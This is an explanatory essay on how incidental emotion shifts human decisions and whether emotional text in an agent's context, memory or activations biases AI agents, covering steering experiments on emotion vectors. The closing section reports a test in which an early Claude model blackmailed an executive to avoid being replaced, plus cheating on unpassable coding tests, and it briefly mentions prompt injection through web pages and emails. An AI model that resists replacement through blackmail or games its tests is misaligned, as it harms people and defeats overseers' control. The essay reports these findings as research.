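# Incidental emotional context and the decisions of autonomous AI agents

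## Incidental emotion and its effects on human decisions

Incidental emotion is emotion caused by something unrelated to the decision at hand. For example, a driver who gets a speeding ticket in the morning may judge a stranger more harshly in the afternoon. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, uses this example to explain research on anger and trust. If the driver were deciding whether to contest the ticket, the same anger would be integral emotion, which arises from the decision itself, its options or its consequences. Psychologists have studied incidental emotion since about 1970, mostly by using a film, a memory or a story to evoke an emotion (an emotion induction) and then giving people an unrelated task. The emotion's influence on that task is called carry-over.

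The same question now arises for AI agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, calls a tool such as a search engine or an email program, reads the text that comes back (the tool output), and chooses again. Its context is all the text available to it when it produces its next output, including the user's instructions, its own earlier steps and every document it has opened. An agent comparing insurance quotes may therefore have a customer's furious complaint and a report of a fatal crash in its context when it picks a policy, though neither is relevant to the choice. Language models learn from human writing, in which frightened and angry people behave differently from calm ones, so such text may also shift an agent's choices. This possibility doesn't depend on the model feeling anything. The predictions come from well-known experiments on humans, but the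 evidence from those experiments is weaker than their fame suggests.

Emotions are about something in a way that moods are not. In *Mood as Information*, the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore (2003) note that people are angry "about" something but "in" a bad mood. They think this difference affects how readily a feeling carries over to unrelated judgements. People can usually tell what an emotion is about, so they are less likely to mistake it for a reaction to something else. A mood usually has no obvious source, so anger may affect unrelated judgements most once it has faded into irritation and the person has lost track of what caused it.

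### Why a feeling would carry over

One account holds that people use their feelings as evidence. When they evaluate something, they implicitly ask themselves how they feel about it, and they can mistake a feeling they already had for a response to it. In Schwarz and Clore's version, this requires no deliberate reasoning. People treat whatever comes to mind as relevant unless something in the situation calls its relevance into question. Clore came to the problem from research on attraction, which held that people like whoever is around when they feel good. He wondered why, if that were true, people don't all fall in love with the person who hands out their pay. He suspected that incidental feelings affect only people who have not noticed where the feelings come from.

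Gordon Bower, Alice Isen and their colleagues developed the older explanation, mood-congruent memory, in the late 1970s. A sad mood makes sad memories easier to retrieve, so someone who then evaluates their life, or the odds of an accident, works from a gloomier sample of facts than usual. On this account, the retrieved memories themselves shift the judgment, and knowing why one is sad should help little because those memories are in mind either way.

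Both explanations sort feelings mainly into good and bad. The appraisal-tendency framework, which Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner proposed in 2000, sorts them more finely. An appraisal is a quick evaluation of how certain a situation's outcome is, who is responsible, and how much control one has. Fear and anger are both unpleasant and intense, but fear goes with uncertainty and a lack of control, while anger goes with certainty and a sense of control. According to the framework, an emotion leaves a person inclined to appraise the next situation in the same way. A frightened person then sees a gamble as unpredictable and beyond their control, and avoids it, while an angry person sees the same gamble as manageable. *Fear From Afar, Not So Risky After All*, a study of fear and risk-taking, contrasts this framework with theories based on pleasantness alone, which predict that fear and anger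 shift choices in the same direction.

The accounts can all be partly true, but they differ on what should make the effect go away, and experimenters can test those differences.

### Life satisfaction and the weather

*Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (Schwarz and Clore, 1983) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of feelings from those of memories. Sixty-one undergraduates came to a small, dark, soundproofed room for a supposed study of memory for sounds. Some heard that the room had made earlier participants tense and depressed, others that it had made them elated, and a control group heard nothing about side effects. While supposedly waiting for the memory test, the students described in detail a happy or sad event from their own lives. They then rated how satisfied they were with life in general.

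The experiment was designed to favor the memory account, since every student had just recalled a happy or sad memory on request. If the memories drove the ratings, blaming the room should have changed nothing. But the sad memory had little effect on students who could blame the room for their mood, and more effect on students who felt sad in a room that was supposed to cheer them up. The story about the room mattered only after sad memories. Schwarz and Clore had expected some such asymmetry because they thought people look for explanations of bad moods more than good ones.

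In their famous second experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people from the student directory, pretending to call from out of town, and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Some calls were made on the first two sunny spring days after a long grey stretch, others several days into a spell of rain. The interviewer either did not mention the weather, asked about it in passing, or said that the study was about weather and mood. People reported more satisfaction on sunny days than on rainy ones, but only if the interviewer had not mentioned the weather.

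How big was the difference? The psychologist Uri Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, puts it at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. He also worked out the spread of individual answers from the published test statistics and got a standard deviation of about 1.69. Dividing the gap by the spread gives Cohen's d, the usual measure of effect size for a comparison between two groups:

$$d = \frac{\text{average of group A} - \text{average of group B}}{\text{standard deviation of individual scores}} = \frac{1.7}{1.69} \approx 1.0$$

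Because d has no units, it can be used to compare an effect on a life-satisfaction scale with an effect on a gambling task. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 1.0 means that a random sunny-day respondent reports more satisfaction than a random rainy-day respondent about 76% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

An effect of d = 1.0 from a change in the weather is hard to believe. Simonsohn points out that people who married in the past year and people who lost a spouse differ in life satisfaction by only about 1.5 points on the same scale. The sample was also small. Two kinds of weather and three ways of raising the subject make six groups, with about 14 people in each if the calls divided evenly. The difference between two groups of that size has a standard error of roughly 0.64 points, so the data are compatible with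 a true gap anywhere from about 0.4 to 3 points.

Larger datasets suggest that weather has almost no effect on reported life satisfaction. Feddersen and colleagues, cited by Simonsohn, matched weather records to about 90,000 responses in an Australian household survey and found essentially no effect. Lucas and Lawless (2013) examined more than a million Americans over five years and found that most daily weather conditions were unrelated to life satisfaction. The few significant effects were so small that only a sample of that size could detect them.

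Simonsohn examines whether differences between the original study and these surveys could explain their different results. The original result came from unhappy respondents on rainy days during a rainy spell, not from unusually happy ones on the first day of sun, and Lucas and Lawless found no larger effects on unseasonable days. There is therefore only weak reason to think that the weather must change dramatically to affect people. Students who answer the phone at noon have also been making judgments all morning, so the many earlier questions in the Australian survey may not explain why mood had less effect there. Noisier answers can't explain the difference, since the spread in the Australian data was slightly smaller than in Illinois.

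In an email that Simonsohn reports, Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about the misattribution of mood and that the large surveys never measured mood. This is a fair defence of the theory, which Simonsohn accepts may be right, but it does little to defend the phone survey. If weather hardly affects mood, a phone survey about the weather can't show what happens when people attribute their mood to it. The remaining evidence from 1983 is the soundproofed-room experiment, which had about ten students per condition.

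Other work suggests that many self-reports are fairly robust to mood. In *The Influence of Affective State on Subjective-Report Measurements*, the experimenters put people into good or bad moods, confirmed that this had worked for most of them, and then asked about their working conditions, health and personality. The answers barely changed. A few answers about attitudes and social relations, such as job satisfaction and support from co-workers, may have shifted, but with so many statistical tests, some apparent shifts would be expected by chance.

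### Risk: news stories, fear and anger

Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky studied a situation closer to that of an agent with a news story in its context. In their experiments, published in 1983, people read a short newspaper-style report of one person's death and then estimated how common various causes of death were. The sad reports raised estimates for all the causes, and a happy story lowered them by a comparable amount. Johnson and Tversky had expected the sad reports to raise estimates most for risks that resembled the one in the story, but estimates for quite different risks rose just as much. This counts against a simple memory explanation, since a report of a fatal fire should bring fires to mind more readily than cancer.

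Lerner and Keltner's *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001) distinguished between negative emotions, which Johnson and Tversky had treated as one thing. Fearful people gave pessimistic estimates of risk and preferred safe options, whereas angry people gave optimistic estimates and preferred gambles. The pattern held both for people who were habitually fearful or angry and for people in whom the experimenters had induced the emotion. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people, which is hard to explain with a theory that groups anger and fear together as negative. Lerner and Keltner traced the difference to appraisals of certainty and control, as their framework predicted.

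*The influence of fear on risk taking* (Wake, Wormwood and Satpute, 2020) combined 136 effect sizes from 68 independent samples with a total of 9,544 participants. On average, fear was associated with more caution (r = 0.22). For two groups of equal size, this correlation converts to a Cohen's d of about 0.45, using $d = 2r/\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The meta-analysis included both risky choices and estimates of risk. Its tasks ranged from simple bets, such as a sure $10 against a coin-flip for $20, to tasks with unstated odds, such as the Iowa Gambling Task, which De Vries and colleagues used to study mood.

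That overall figure overstates the effect of incidental emotion in the laboratory because it includes studies that compared anxious people with calmer ones. The breakdown is more informative. The values in its last column were converted with the formula above.

| Subset of effects in Wake and colleagues | Number of effects | Average r | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimenters induced fear | 52 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
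| Naturally varying anxiety, no diagnosis | 65 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Clinically anxious participants | 19 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Tangible rewards at stake | 42 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| No tangible rewards | 94 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Fear induced by a written scenario | 6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Fear induced by a video clip | 6 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Induced fear has an effect of about d = 0.3. In a random pair of one frightened and one calm person, the frightened one is more cautious about 58% of the time. An experimenter would need roughly 175 people per group, many times what Schwarz and Clore had, for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The row for written scenarios is weak evidence about agents, even though they work with text, because it is based on six effects and most of the statistical difference between kinds of induction came from a single study that used neither text nor video.

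Individual effects also varied widely around the average, from r = −0.52, where fear made people much bolder, to 0.84. Wake and colleagues measured this variation with Cochran's Q, which was 1,210.8. It would be about 135 for this many effects if the studies differed only by sampling error. Four effects were statistically significant in the opposite direction, with fear increasing risk-taking. Studies whose inductions produced larger differences in reported fear did not find larger differences in risk-taking (r = 0.11, p = 0.44). Wake and colleagues saw little sign that selective publication had created the average effect, so it is probably real, but it remains largely unexplained why the effect appears in some studies and vanishes or reverses in others.

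Their data also allow a rough check on the appraisal-tendency framework. Some experiments compared frightened people with a neutral group, and others compared them with an angry group. If fear makes people more cautious and anger makes them bolder, the gap should be larger when the comparison group is angry. It was smaller, with an average r of 0.13 against 0.25 for neutral comparison groups. The difference was not significant and only 15 effects used an angry comparison group, so this is only weak evidence against the framework.

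Results on anger are mixed. *Revisiting the Effects of Anger on Risk-Taking* (Ferrer, Maclay et al., 2017) pooled data from its three experiments and found that incidental anger was more likely to produce risky choices in men than in women. This finding qualifies the framework, and Lerner, who helped develop it, was a co-author. *Fear, Anger, and Risk Preference Reversals* (She, Eimontaite et al., 2017) described earlier tests of the framework on risky choice as contradictory. Those tests had used Western samples, and culture might matter, so the paper tested the framework in China.

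Framing might explain some of the inconsistency. People choose differently depending on whether an experimenter describes the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost, and *Fear and anger have opposite effects on risk seeking* reports the contrast between the two emotions for choices framed as gains. But a wider meta-analysis, *The influence of incidental emotions on decision making under risk*, pools 28 experiments on specific emotions and finds that neither framing nor real money changes the effect. Wake and colleagues had found that real stakes mattered for fear, so the two reviews also disagree about money. The wider review partly supports the framework. It finds that different emotions have different effects on risky choice, but only some of these effects are in the direction the framework predicts.

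Johnson and Tversky's result broadly holds up. Across 63 effects, Wake and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.17 between fear and estimates of risk, which supports the claim that fear makes the world look more dangerous. This correlation isn't a test of the more interesting finding, that the subject of the story makes no difference.

### Trust and unfair offers

In *Feeling and Believing*, Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) report five experiments in which incidental happiness and gratitude raised trust in unrelated people and anger lowered it. Emotions in which someone else seems in control (anger and gratitude) and happiness, which involves only a weak sense of who is in control, influenced trust significantly more than pride and guilt, where the person feels responsible, or sadness, where circumstances are to blame. Dunn and Schweitzer argue that anger affects trust because anger is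 usually about what another person has done, and trust is a judgement about what another person will do. On this reading, people most easily mistake an old feeling for a response to a new person when that person could have caused that kind of feeling. This explanation joins the feelings-as-evidence account to the appraisal account, and it predicts that the same unpleasant experience should affect some judgements but not others.

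Experimenters rarely induce one emotion at a time. A passage written to make people angry often makes them anxious or sad as well, so the result of an experiment on anger and trust may not be due to anger. *The influence of emotion on trust* addresses this problem with a statistical method for separating the routes by which inducing an emotion could affect behaviour. It applies the method to a trust game, in which one player hands money to another in the hope of getting some back. In that game, negative emotions lowered trust only under certain conditions.

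Katia Harlé and Alan Sanfey (2007) showed people short film clips and then had them respond to offers in the ultimatum game. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, yet people often refuse offers they find insulting. Participants who had watched a sad clip accepted fewer unfair offers than those who had watched a neutral one, although the film had nothing to do with the proposer.

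*The impact of depression on social economic decision making*, by Harlé, Allen and Sanfey, compared 15 depressed people with 23 others. The depressed participants reported feeling worse about unfair offers but accepted significantly more of them. With 38 participants, this result is also fragile, but it is a reason not to assume that depression affects decisions in the same way as sadness from a film clip, only more strongly. It also suggests that how people say they feel about an offer may not match what they do about it. This distinction matters for AI systems, whose reports about their own states are even harder to interpret.

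### What to look for in an agent

In people, incidental emotion carries over into unrelated tasks, the direction of its effect depends on the emotion, and the effect weakens when the person notices the source of the emotion. Researchers can look for the same three features in an agent.

Carry-over differs from ordinary reading in that the emotional influence persists into later decisions. An agent that writes a gloomy summary of a gloomy document is doing its job, but if it then declines a sound investment, it may be showing carry-over. In people, the influence can outlast the feeling. *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making* describes a sequence of ultimatum games and dictator games (in which one player decides how much to give), where people based later choices on those they had made during a passing emotion. One proposed reason is that people like to act consistently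 with their past choices. Agents have an obvious counterpart, since an agent's earlier decisions stay in its context and it rereads them before making the next one.

The direction of the effect depends on the emotion, which helps to rule out less interesting explanations. If frightening, enraging and sad passages all make an agent equally cautious, or all make it slightly worse at its task, the passages may be acting as a distraction or as a general signal that things are going badly. The effect also depends on what the person is judging. *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, a review of how feelings combine in judgements, describes an experiment in which people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the pleasant room rated their lives as better but their own housing as worse, presumably because they compared their housing with the room.

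People show the contrast between fear and anger only inconsistently. If an agent shows it much more clearly, the agent could be reproducing the published prediction, because the theory may well have been in the language model's training data.

In practice, the most useful sign of incidental emotion is that its effect weakens when people notice its source. The best-known demonstration of this, the weather survey, is the result that has held up least well, but other studies support the finding. Dunn and Schweitzer found that emotions had no influence on trust when people knew where the emotions came from, or when they knew the other person very well. Schwarz and Clore cite several further experiments in which specific emotions lost their effect once people had reason to think them irrelevant to the judgement. The equivalent for an agent is a sentence saying that the upsetting message has no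 bearing on the task. However, a language model can take such a sentence as an instruction to ignore the message, so a weaker effect afterwards could come from following that instruction rather than from anything like a person discounting a mood.

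## How emotional material reaches an agent, and when its influence is a bias

A person can stay frightened after a film ends, but a language model's weights (the numbers it acquired in training) don't change during ordinary use, so they can't carry a similar after-effect from one output to the next. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) names two other places where information can last: the context, and stores outside the model, such as profiles and logs, from which a product copies selected pieces into the context. A distressing email can influence a later decision only if the email, or something the agent wrote or did because of it, is in the context when the agent decides. How long the influence could last therefore depends largely on how the agent's software keeps and discards text.

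### How long the text stays

In most popular agents, the context grows with every round of the loop. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes this, with OpenAI's coding agent Codex as its main example. The context starts with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and descriptions of the tools, and the software sends all of it to the model again in each round. One request can take dozens of rounds, so an upsetting paragraph that arrives in round 3 is still in the input in round 30 unless something has removed it.

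A model accepts only a limited amount of text, so the software shortens the context as it nears that limit. This step is called compaction. Usually the model writes a summary of the session, which replaces the history. The next compaction works from that summary, not the original text. A summary might record a complaint but leave out how angry the customer was, or it might include a phrase like "customer extremely upset" that every later summary copies.

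Emotional material most obviously reaches an agent through user messages. People often write to models in an emotional tone, as *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?* (2026) notes, and their words tend to stay in the context. *CTXAgent* (2026) describes an agent that decides what to discard, but its instructions require it to keep facts the user stated. The default summary prompt in *Context editing*, Anthropic's guide for developers who use its Claude models, also lists the user's preferences and domain-specific details among the things to include. If someone mentions a divorce while asking for a household budget and then moves on to another task in the same session, the divorce will probably still be in the context.

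Retrieved documents, such as complaint files and web pages, usually reach an agent as tool outputs, alongside error messages and replies from outside services. Tool results made up 56% of the context in a coding agent that *CliffCompaction* (2026) examined, though the mix would differ in an agent that handles email. Many programs discard tool results first. Anthropic's default settings for clearing them take effect only once the input passes 100,000 tokens, then replace all but the three most recent results with placeholders. A distressing document therefore stays in context to the end of a short task. *CliffCompaction* instead selects what to remove by length, so it would discard a long report of a tragedy but keep a two-line insult.

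Clearing a document from an agent's context doesn't clear the model's own reasoning and notes about it. Recent Claude models keep their written reasoning from every earlier turn by default, and an agent with a memory tool is warned before clearing starts so it can save what it considers important. A note such as "this customer is furious, be careful" can easily remain after the letter that prompted it is cleared.

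An agent that checks the headlines every hour may lose each article soon after reading it, but during a bad week new articles can keep its context bleak. Developers can also exempt chosen tools from clearing, as the sample code in Anthropic's guide does for web search, so that old stories found with those tools stay in the context too.

Messages from other agents often arrive in the same way as tool outputs because, as Tirmazi and colleagues note, a tool can be another agent. The receiving agent then sees the other agent's report but not the documents behind it, and the report may have lost or exaggerated the documents' emotional tone. The second agent starts its task with this report after the first agent has finished the task that produced it.

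Stored memory is the clearest route for emotional material to pass from one task to another. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that chat assistants now commonly paste their notes about a user into the system prompt of every new conversation, where the notes remain throughout. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) proposes a memory format with a field for the emotional intensity of what the user said, which would make a permanent record of a passing mood. The paper's pilot used only synthetic data.

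Irrelevant memories affect models' answers. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models sets of memories together with questions to which some of those memories were irrelevant, and the median model let them intrude inappropriately in 53% of cases. The researchers had searched for cases that cause this failure, so the figure does not measure how often it happens in ordinary use, and they tested only chat assistants without tools. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, including office assistants that handle email and memos. Violations caused by memory, such as mentioning one patient's treatment to another, became more common as ordinary memories accumulated. Neither study was about emotion, but they show that material stored in memory can influence a model where it is not relevant.

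### Evidence, requests and tone

Suppose a plainly terrified customer writes that a supplier's battery caught fire in her kitchen and begs the company never to buy from that supplier again. Her letter could affect an agent that is choosing a battery supplier in three ways. The agent could treat the fire as evidence about the batteries, as it should. It could act on her plea, which is appropriate only if she has some authority over the purchase. Or her terror could make it more cautious in general, even about an unrelated choice between two courier firms, and only this third effect is carry-over.

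Security researchers mostly study the second route. Attackers hide instructions in web pages or emails, hoping an agent will obey them, and an emotional appeal can serve the same purpose without looking like an instruction. Ho, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) that context nobody designed to manipulate a model may bias it too. Filters for malicious content would not flag a sincere letter of grief.

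The three routes are hard to separate in practice, as the best evidence that emotional conversations affect later tasks shows. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had five Claude models talk to a user who described a painful event, such as losing a pet or a job, asked for kindness rather than advice, and mentioned a hobby in which criticism hurt. Each model could write itself a note, which was loaded into fresh sessions where the model judged other work by the user. With a note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem, the weaker of two, in 55% of pairs, compared with 21% without one, and missed the errors in 29% of wrong mathematical solutions, compared with 22%. The later tasks involved giving feedback on a piece of work, so the results don't show what would happen when a model takes many steps with tools.

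The models may have been responding to the user's request more than to the sadness. About 48% of the notes contained an explicit rule for evaluating the user's work, which suggests that the models were often following an instruction but taking it too far. A second set of messages supports this reading. In these, the user had suffered a setback, such as a failed exam, because earlier feedback had let errors through, and was frustrated at being reassured. These messages made judgments harsher. Claude Opus 4.7 went from finding false flaws in about 1% of sound arguments to finding them in 60%. If distress alone were responsible, it would be odd for one unhappy story to make the models too soft and another to make them too harsh. Grief and frustration are different emotions, so the comparison isn't decisive, but the requests are the simpler explanation. Liang and colleagues only compared notes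 with no notes. Separating the effect of the request from that of the sadness would require a test in which the user asks for the same kindness without the sad story.

It can also be right to remember someone's distress. *Locomo-Plus* (2026), a test of conversational memory, includes a user whose boss yelled at them over a mistake. Weeks later, the user mentions having redesigned the workflow and asked two coworkers to check it. A good reply connects the two, because the earlier distress is evidence about the user and explains their caution.

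### Defining the effect

To isolate tone, an experimenter can give an agent the same task many times, sometimes with an emotional passage in its context and sometimes with a matched neutral control, a passage with the same facts, length and position but without the emotion. The effect is the difference between the two averages:

$$\Delta = E[f(\text{action}) \mid \text{task, emotional passage}] - E[f(\text{action}) \mid \text{task, matched neutral control}]$$

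Here *f* turns an action into a number, such as 1 if the agent takes a gamble and 0 if it doesn't, or the amount of money it offers a partner. *E* is the average over repeated runs. The passage is incidental if the best action is the same with either version. In that case, a nonzero Δ is a bias, because the passage gave the agent no reason to choose differently. Liang and colleagues set a similar condition in their experiments by choosing later tasks where the right behaviour doesn't depend on the memory.

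Both the averaging and the matching are necessary. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models as agents on the same tasks five times each. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even with adjustable randomness set to zero where the provider allowed it. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed many models' success rates. A single pair of runs is therefore almost no evidence of an emotional effect, and a carelessly written control could produce a gap caused more by phrasing than by emotional content.

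Carry-over is also harder to detect than a leaked fact. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran each request with and without memory, and attributed a violation to memory only if the run without it was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. If an agent picks the cautious option after reading an email from someone who is grieving, no phrase in the purchase order comes from the email, so only averages over many runs can reveal its influence.

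### A purchasing agent

In an invented example, an AI purchasing agent must choose between two suppliers. The first offers a sure saving of $8,000. The second offers a 50% chance of saving $20,000 and otherwise saves nothing, so its average saving is $10,000. While working, the agent opens an email from an unrelated thread in which an employee asks to move a meeting because her father has died. One version of the email expresses her grief, and a control version gives the same facts at the same length in the flat style of an absence form.

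The agent picks the gamble in 70 of 100 runs after the neutral email and in 55 of 100 after the grieving one. With *f* equal to 1 for the gamble, Δ is −0.15, a shift of 15 points toward caution. Average savings are:

$$\text{neutral: } 0.70 \times 10{,}000 + 0.30 \times 8{,}000 = 9{,}400$$

$$\text{grieving: } 0.55 \times 10{,}000 + 0.45 \times 8{,}000 = 9{,}100$$

So the grief costs the company $300 per decision, though this estimate is rough because there were only 100 runs of each kind. The 95% interval for the shift is about 2 to 28 points, which corresponds to a cost of $35 to $565.

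The $300 figure also applies only if average savings are all the company cares about. A company short of cash might sensibly prefer the sure $8,000, and then the email expressing grief would have nudged the agent toward the better choice. Its influence would still be a bias, because the agent would have been right by accident. An email that made the agent more willing to take risks would have pushed it toward the worse choice.

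If the email is replaced with a report that the second supplier's factory has burned down, the chance of the larger saving falls to roughly zero, and the agent picks the gamble in only 5 of 100 runs. This shift of 65 points is more than four times as large as the first one, but it is correct. An agent that ignored the fire and still gambled in 70 runs would save an average of $2,400, compared with $7,600 for the agent that took the fire into account. A large shift after a frightening document therefore can't be called a bias until someone has worked out how the document should have changed the agent's choices.

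### Bad news that might matter

Most real cases fall between the funeral and the fire. Suppose the agent reads that the economy is sliding into recession and bankruptcies are rising. The article doesn't mention either supplier, but suppliers can fail in recessions, so some caution may be reasonable.

In the example, the gamble is worth $20,000 times the chance that it pays off, so it beats the sure saving of $8,000 if that chance is above 40%. If the news justifies lowering the estimate from 50% to 45%, the gamble is worth $9,000 and is still the best choice, so the article is incidental by the definition above, even though it is somewhat relevant. If the news justifies lowering it to 35%, the gamble is worth $7,000 and the agent should switch to the sure saving. But nobody can work out the right probability from a newspaper article, and the recession might also give the company good reason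 to value certainty more than it did last month.

An experimenter doesn't have to settle this in order to measure the effect of tone. It is enough to add a third version, a dry report with the same figures as the alarming one, and split the total shift in two:

$$\text{alarming} - \text{unrelated} = (\text{alarming} - \text{dry}) + (\text{dry} - \text{unrelated})$$

Suppose the agent gambles in 70 of 100 runs after unrelated neutral text, 62 after the dry report and 50 after the alarming one. The 8-point drop from the unrelated text to the dry report is the agent's response to the facts, and economists could argue about whether it is too strong. The further 12-point drop is due to the way the article was written. Even that isn't certain to be a bias, because a journalist's alarm can be evidence of how serious the situation is. The more completely the article's figures describe the situation,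 the less its tone adds to them and the stronger the case for calling the drop a bias.

Outside the laboratory, the news changes as the agent accumulates context. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, dated January 2000 to August 2001, as the company was heading for collapse. The agent's violations increased over time, but so did those of an agent without memory. Much of the increase that had looked like an effect of memory came from the mail, which was growing in volume and becoming more sensitive. Someone who watched a purchasing agent become more cautious over those months could similarly blame gloomy emails for caution that the company's situation fully justified.

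## What emotional text does inside a language model

Researchers often can't tell from an agent's choices why it became more cautious, so some look inside the model. They record the numbers it computes while reading an emotional passage and check whether any trace of the passage remains in them when it processes something else. They also alter those numbers to see whether the model's behaviour changes. The most detailed study of this kind is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), carried out at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

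### How earlier text reaches a later decision

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces an activation for the token, a long list of numbers that encodes what the model has computed about it so far. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers and activations of 4,608 numbers each. The layers bring in information from earlier tokens through a step called attention, which gives some of those tokens a lot of weight and others almost none.

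Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, write this as a function. In slightly simplified notation:

$$h_i = F(h_{<i},\, x_i;\, \Theta)$$

A language model's weights are the same in every run, but its activation at each token also depends on the activations of the earlier tokens. The word "supplier" in a purchase order therefore gets a slightly different activation after an email expressing grief than after an emotionally neutral one, and the model's next words depend on that activation. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) shows such a difference building up across layers. Its prompts asked for different emotions but ended in the same tokens. The activations at the last token started out identical, and from layer 9 onwards they separated into clusters by emotion.

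The model's attention may give the email expressing grief almost no weight by the time the agent picks a supplier, so the email's effect on that choice has to be measured.

### Activation steering

Researchers can also change an activation directly. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to it while the model is running:

$$h' = h + \alpha s$$

The original activation is *h*, and *s* is the steering vector, a list of numbers of the same length as *h* that points in the direction of some concept. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and a negative α reverses its direction. The model continues its computation with the result, *h′*, in place of *h*. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model returns to normal once the researcher stops adding the vector.

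Suppose an activation had only two numbers, *h* = (3, 4), and the direction for fear was *s* = (0, 1). With α = 2.5, the steered activation is (3, 6.5). Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strengths relative to the average length of an activation. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so if that were the average, the steering strength would be 2.5 / 5 = 0.5.

The same direction can also measure an emotion. The projection of *h* onto *s* is how far the activation extends in that direction, which is 4 in the example before steering and 6.5 after. A vector used this way is called a probe. Probing shows whether a pattern is present, while steering tests whether the pattern affects what the model does.

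### Vectors for 171 emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues began with a list of 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "desperate". For each emotion, Claude wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics in which a character experienced it, for a total of 205,200 stories. The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations in each one from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. If $m_e$ is the average for all stories about emotion *e*, the emotion vector is:

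$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} m_k$$

The stories for every emotion covered the same topics, so the subtraction removed most of what the stories shared and left what distinguishes one emotion, such as fear, from the other 170. To reduce the unrelated influences that remained, the researchers found the main directions in which activations vary across emotionally neutral conversations and removed them from the vectors.

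The researchers then checked that the vectors corresponded to emotions. In a large collection of other documents, the passages that activated each vector most strongly illustrated the right emotion. The "desperate" vector made the model more likely to produce words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". Messages that implied an emotion without naming it also activated the expected vectors. For example, a message about the death of a user's dog activated the "sad" vector.

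In the most convincing check, a user wrote "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", and only the dose varied, from safe to dangerous. The researchers measured activity just before the model's reply. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that as the dose rose, activity along the "afraid" vector increased and activity along the "calm" vector decreased. The message contained no emotional vocabulary, so the vectors can't simply be responding to emotional words.

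To separate the danger from the user's mood, another version described a user who felt great, was no longer in pain, and wanted more of the drug. The "terrified" vector was more active when the user had taken 8,000 mg than 1,000 mg, mainly in the later layers. This complicates the use of a matched neutral control, because a flat report of a fatal crash might activate "afraid" nearly as much as a vivid one. A small difference between the two versions therefore wouldn't show that the crash itself had no influence.

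### Steering the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues next tested whether the vectors affect choices. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude which activity it would prefer in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs, then turned its answers into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into spreadsheets 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (r = 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (r = −0.74).

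An emotion could correlate with Claude's preferences without causing them, since fraud, for example, is both hostile and something Claude avoids for other reasons. The researchers therefore steered half of the activities, adding an emotion vector at strength 0.5 to the tokens describing them, and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the activities' scores by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors tested, the emotions that had correlated most strongly with preference also shifted it most (r = 0.85).

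These effects are large, but they are closer to those of integral emotion than incidental emotion. The researchers attached bliss or hostility to the option itself, much as if a person felt dread whenever they looked at one of two job offers. Testing for carry-over would require adding the vector only to an unrelated passage earlier in the context. The choices were also hypothetical, made in single exchanges without tools or consequences.

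### The blackmail scenario

The shutdown scenario is closer to an agent's work. Claude plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Anthropic ran the scenario on an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 and notes that the released model rarely resorts to blackmail.

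The early version blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Steering with "desperate" raised the rate, and steering with "calm" lowered it. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives the rates as 72% with "desperate" and zero with "calm". Both figures need some caution because they are second-hand and the paper misdescribes how Anthropic's team found its vectors. Anthropic reports similar effects on cheating in programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass.

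The results for other emotions were less straightforward. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. This loosely resembles the finding that frightened people avoid risks, although blackmail differs from a gamble in many ways.

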